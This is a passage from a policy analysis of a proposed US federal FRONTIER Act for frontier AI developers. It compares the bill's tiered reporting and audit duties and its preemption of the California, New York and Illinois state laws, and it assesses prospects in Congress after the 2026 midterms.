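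- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce.
- Developers that earned over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on development in the past three years would also publish a framework and hire an auditor to certify that they follow it.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would need a licensed organisation to judge, every six months, whether the framework is good enough.

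The third duty goes further than the Illinois audit because the outside organisation would assess the framework itself. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state law gives an official. King points out a gap in the bill, since a company that spent far more than $10 billion before earning any revenue would escape the strictest level.

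The new bill would override state rules only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but these make up most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. King describes the override as taking precedence over new state laws, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, reports that the sponsor's summary lists all three existing laws among those it would displace. The summary is the better guide to what the sponsor intended. The commentary also warns that the bill did not make the override depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, states would still be unable to enforce theirs, so the requirements that had spread through three states and then to Congress would no longer apply anywhere.

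Illinois anticipated part of this problem. All three states let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. That condition protects the audit requirement from a weaker federal standard that leaves state law in place, but not from an act of Congress that overrides state law.

Before signing SB 315, Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus on such a law and that the president still opposed regulation. The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means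 for AI Policy*, but the president remains in office. Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The new Congress may want stricter rules, but its bills will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Londono (2026) sees this as a chance for a light federal law in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. Such a law could resemble SB 53 without the Illinois audit. If it overrode state laws, the common template would spread further and the strictest version would disappear, as happened in New York. Enforcement would also pass from three attorneys general to a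 department that answers to the president.

If Congress passes nothing, New York's law and most of Illinois's will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois developers will owe their first audits a year later.
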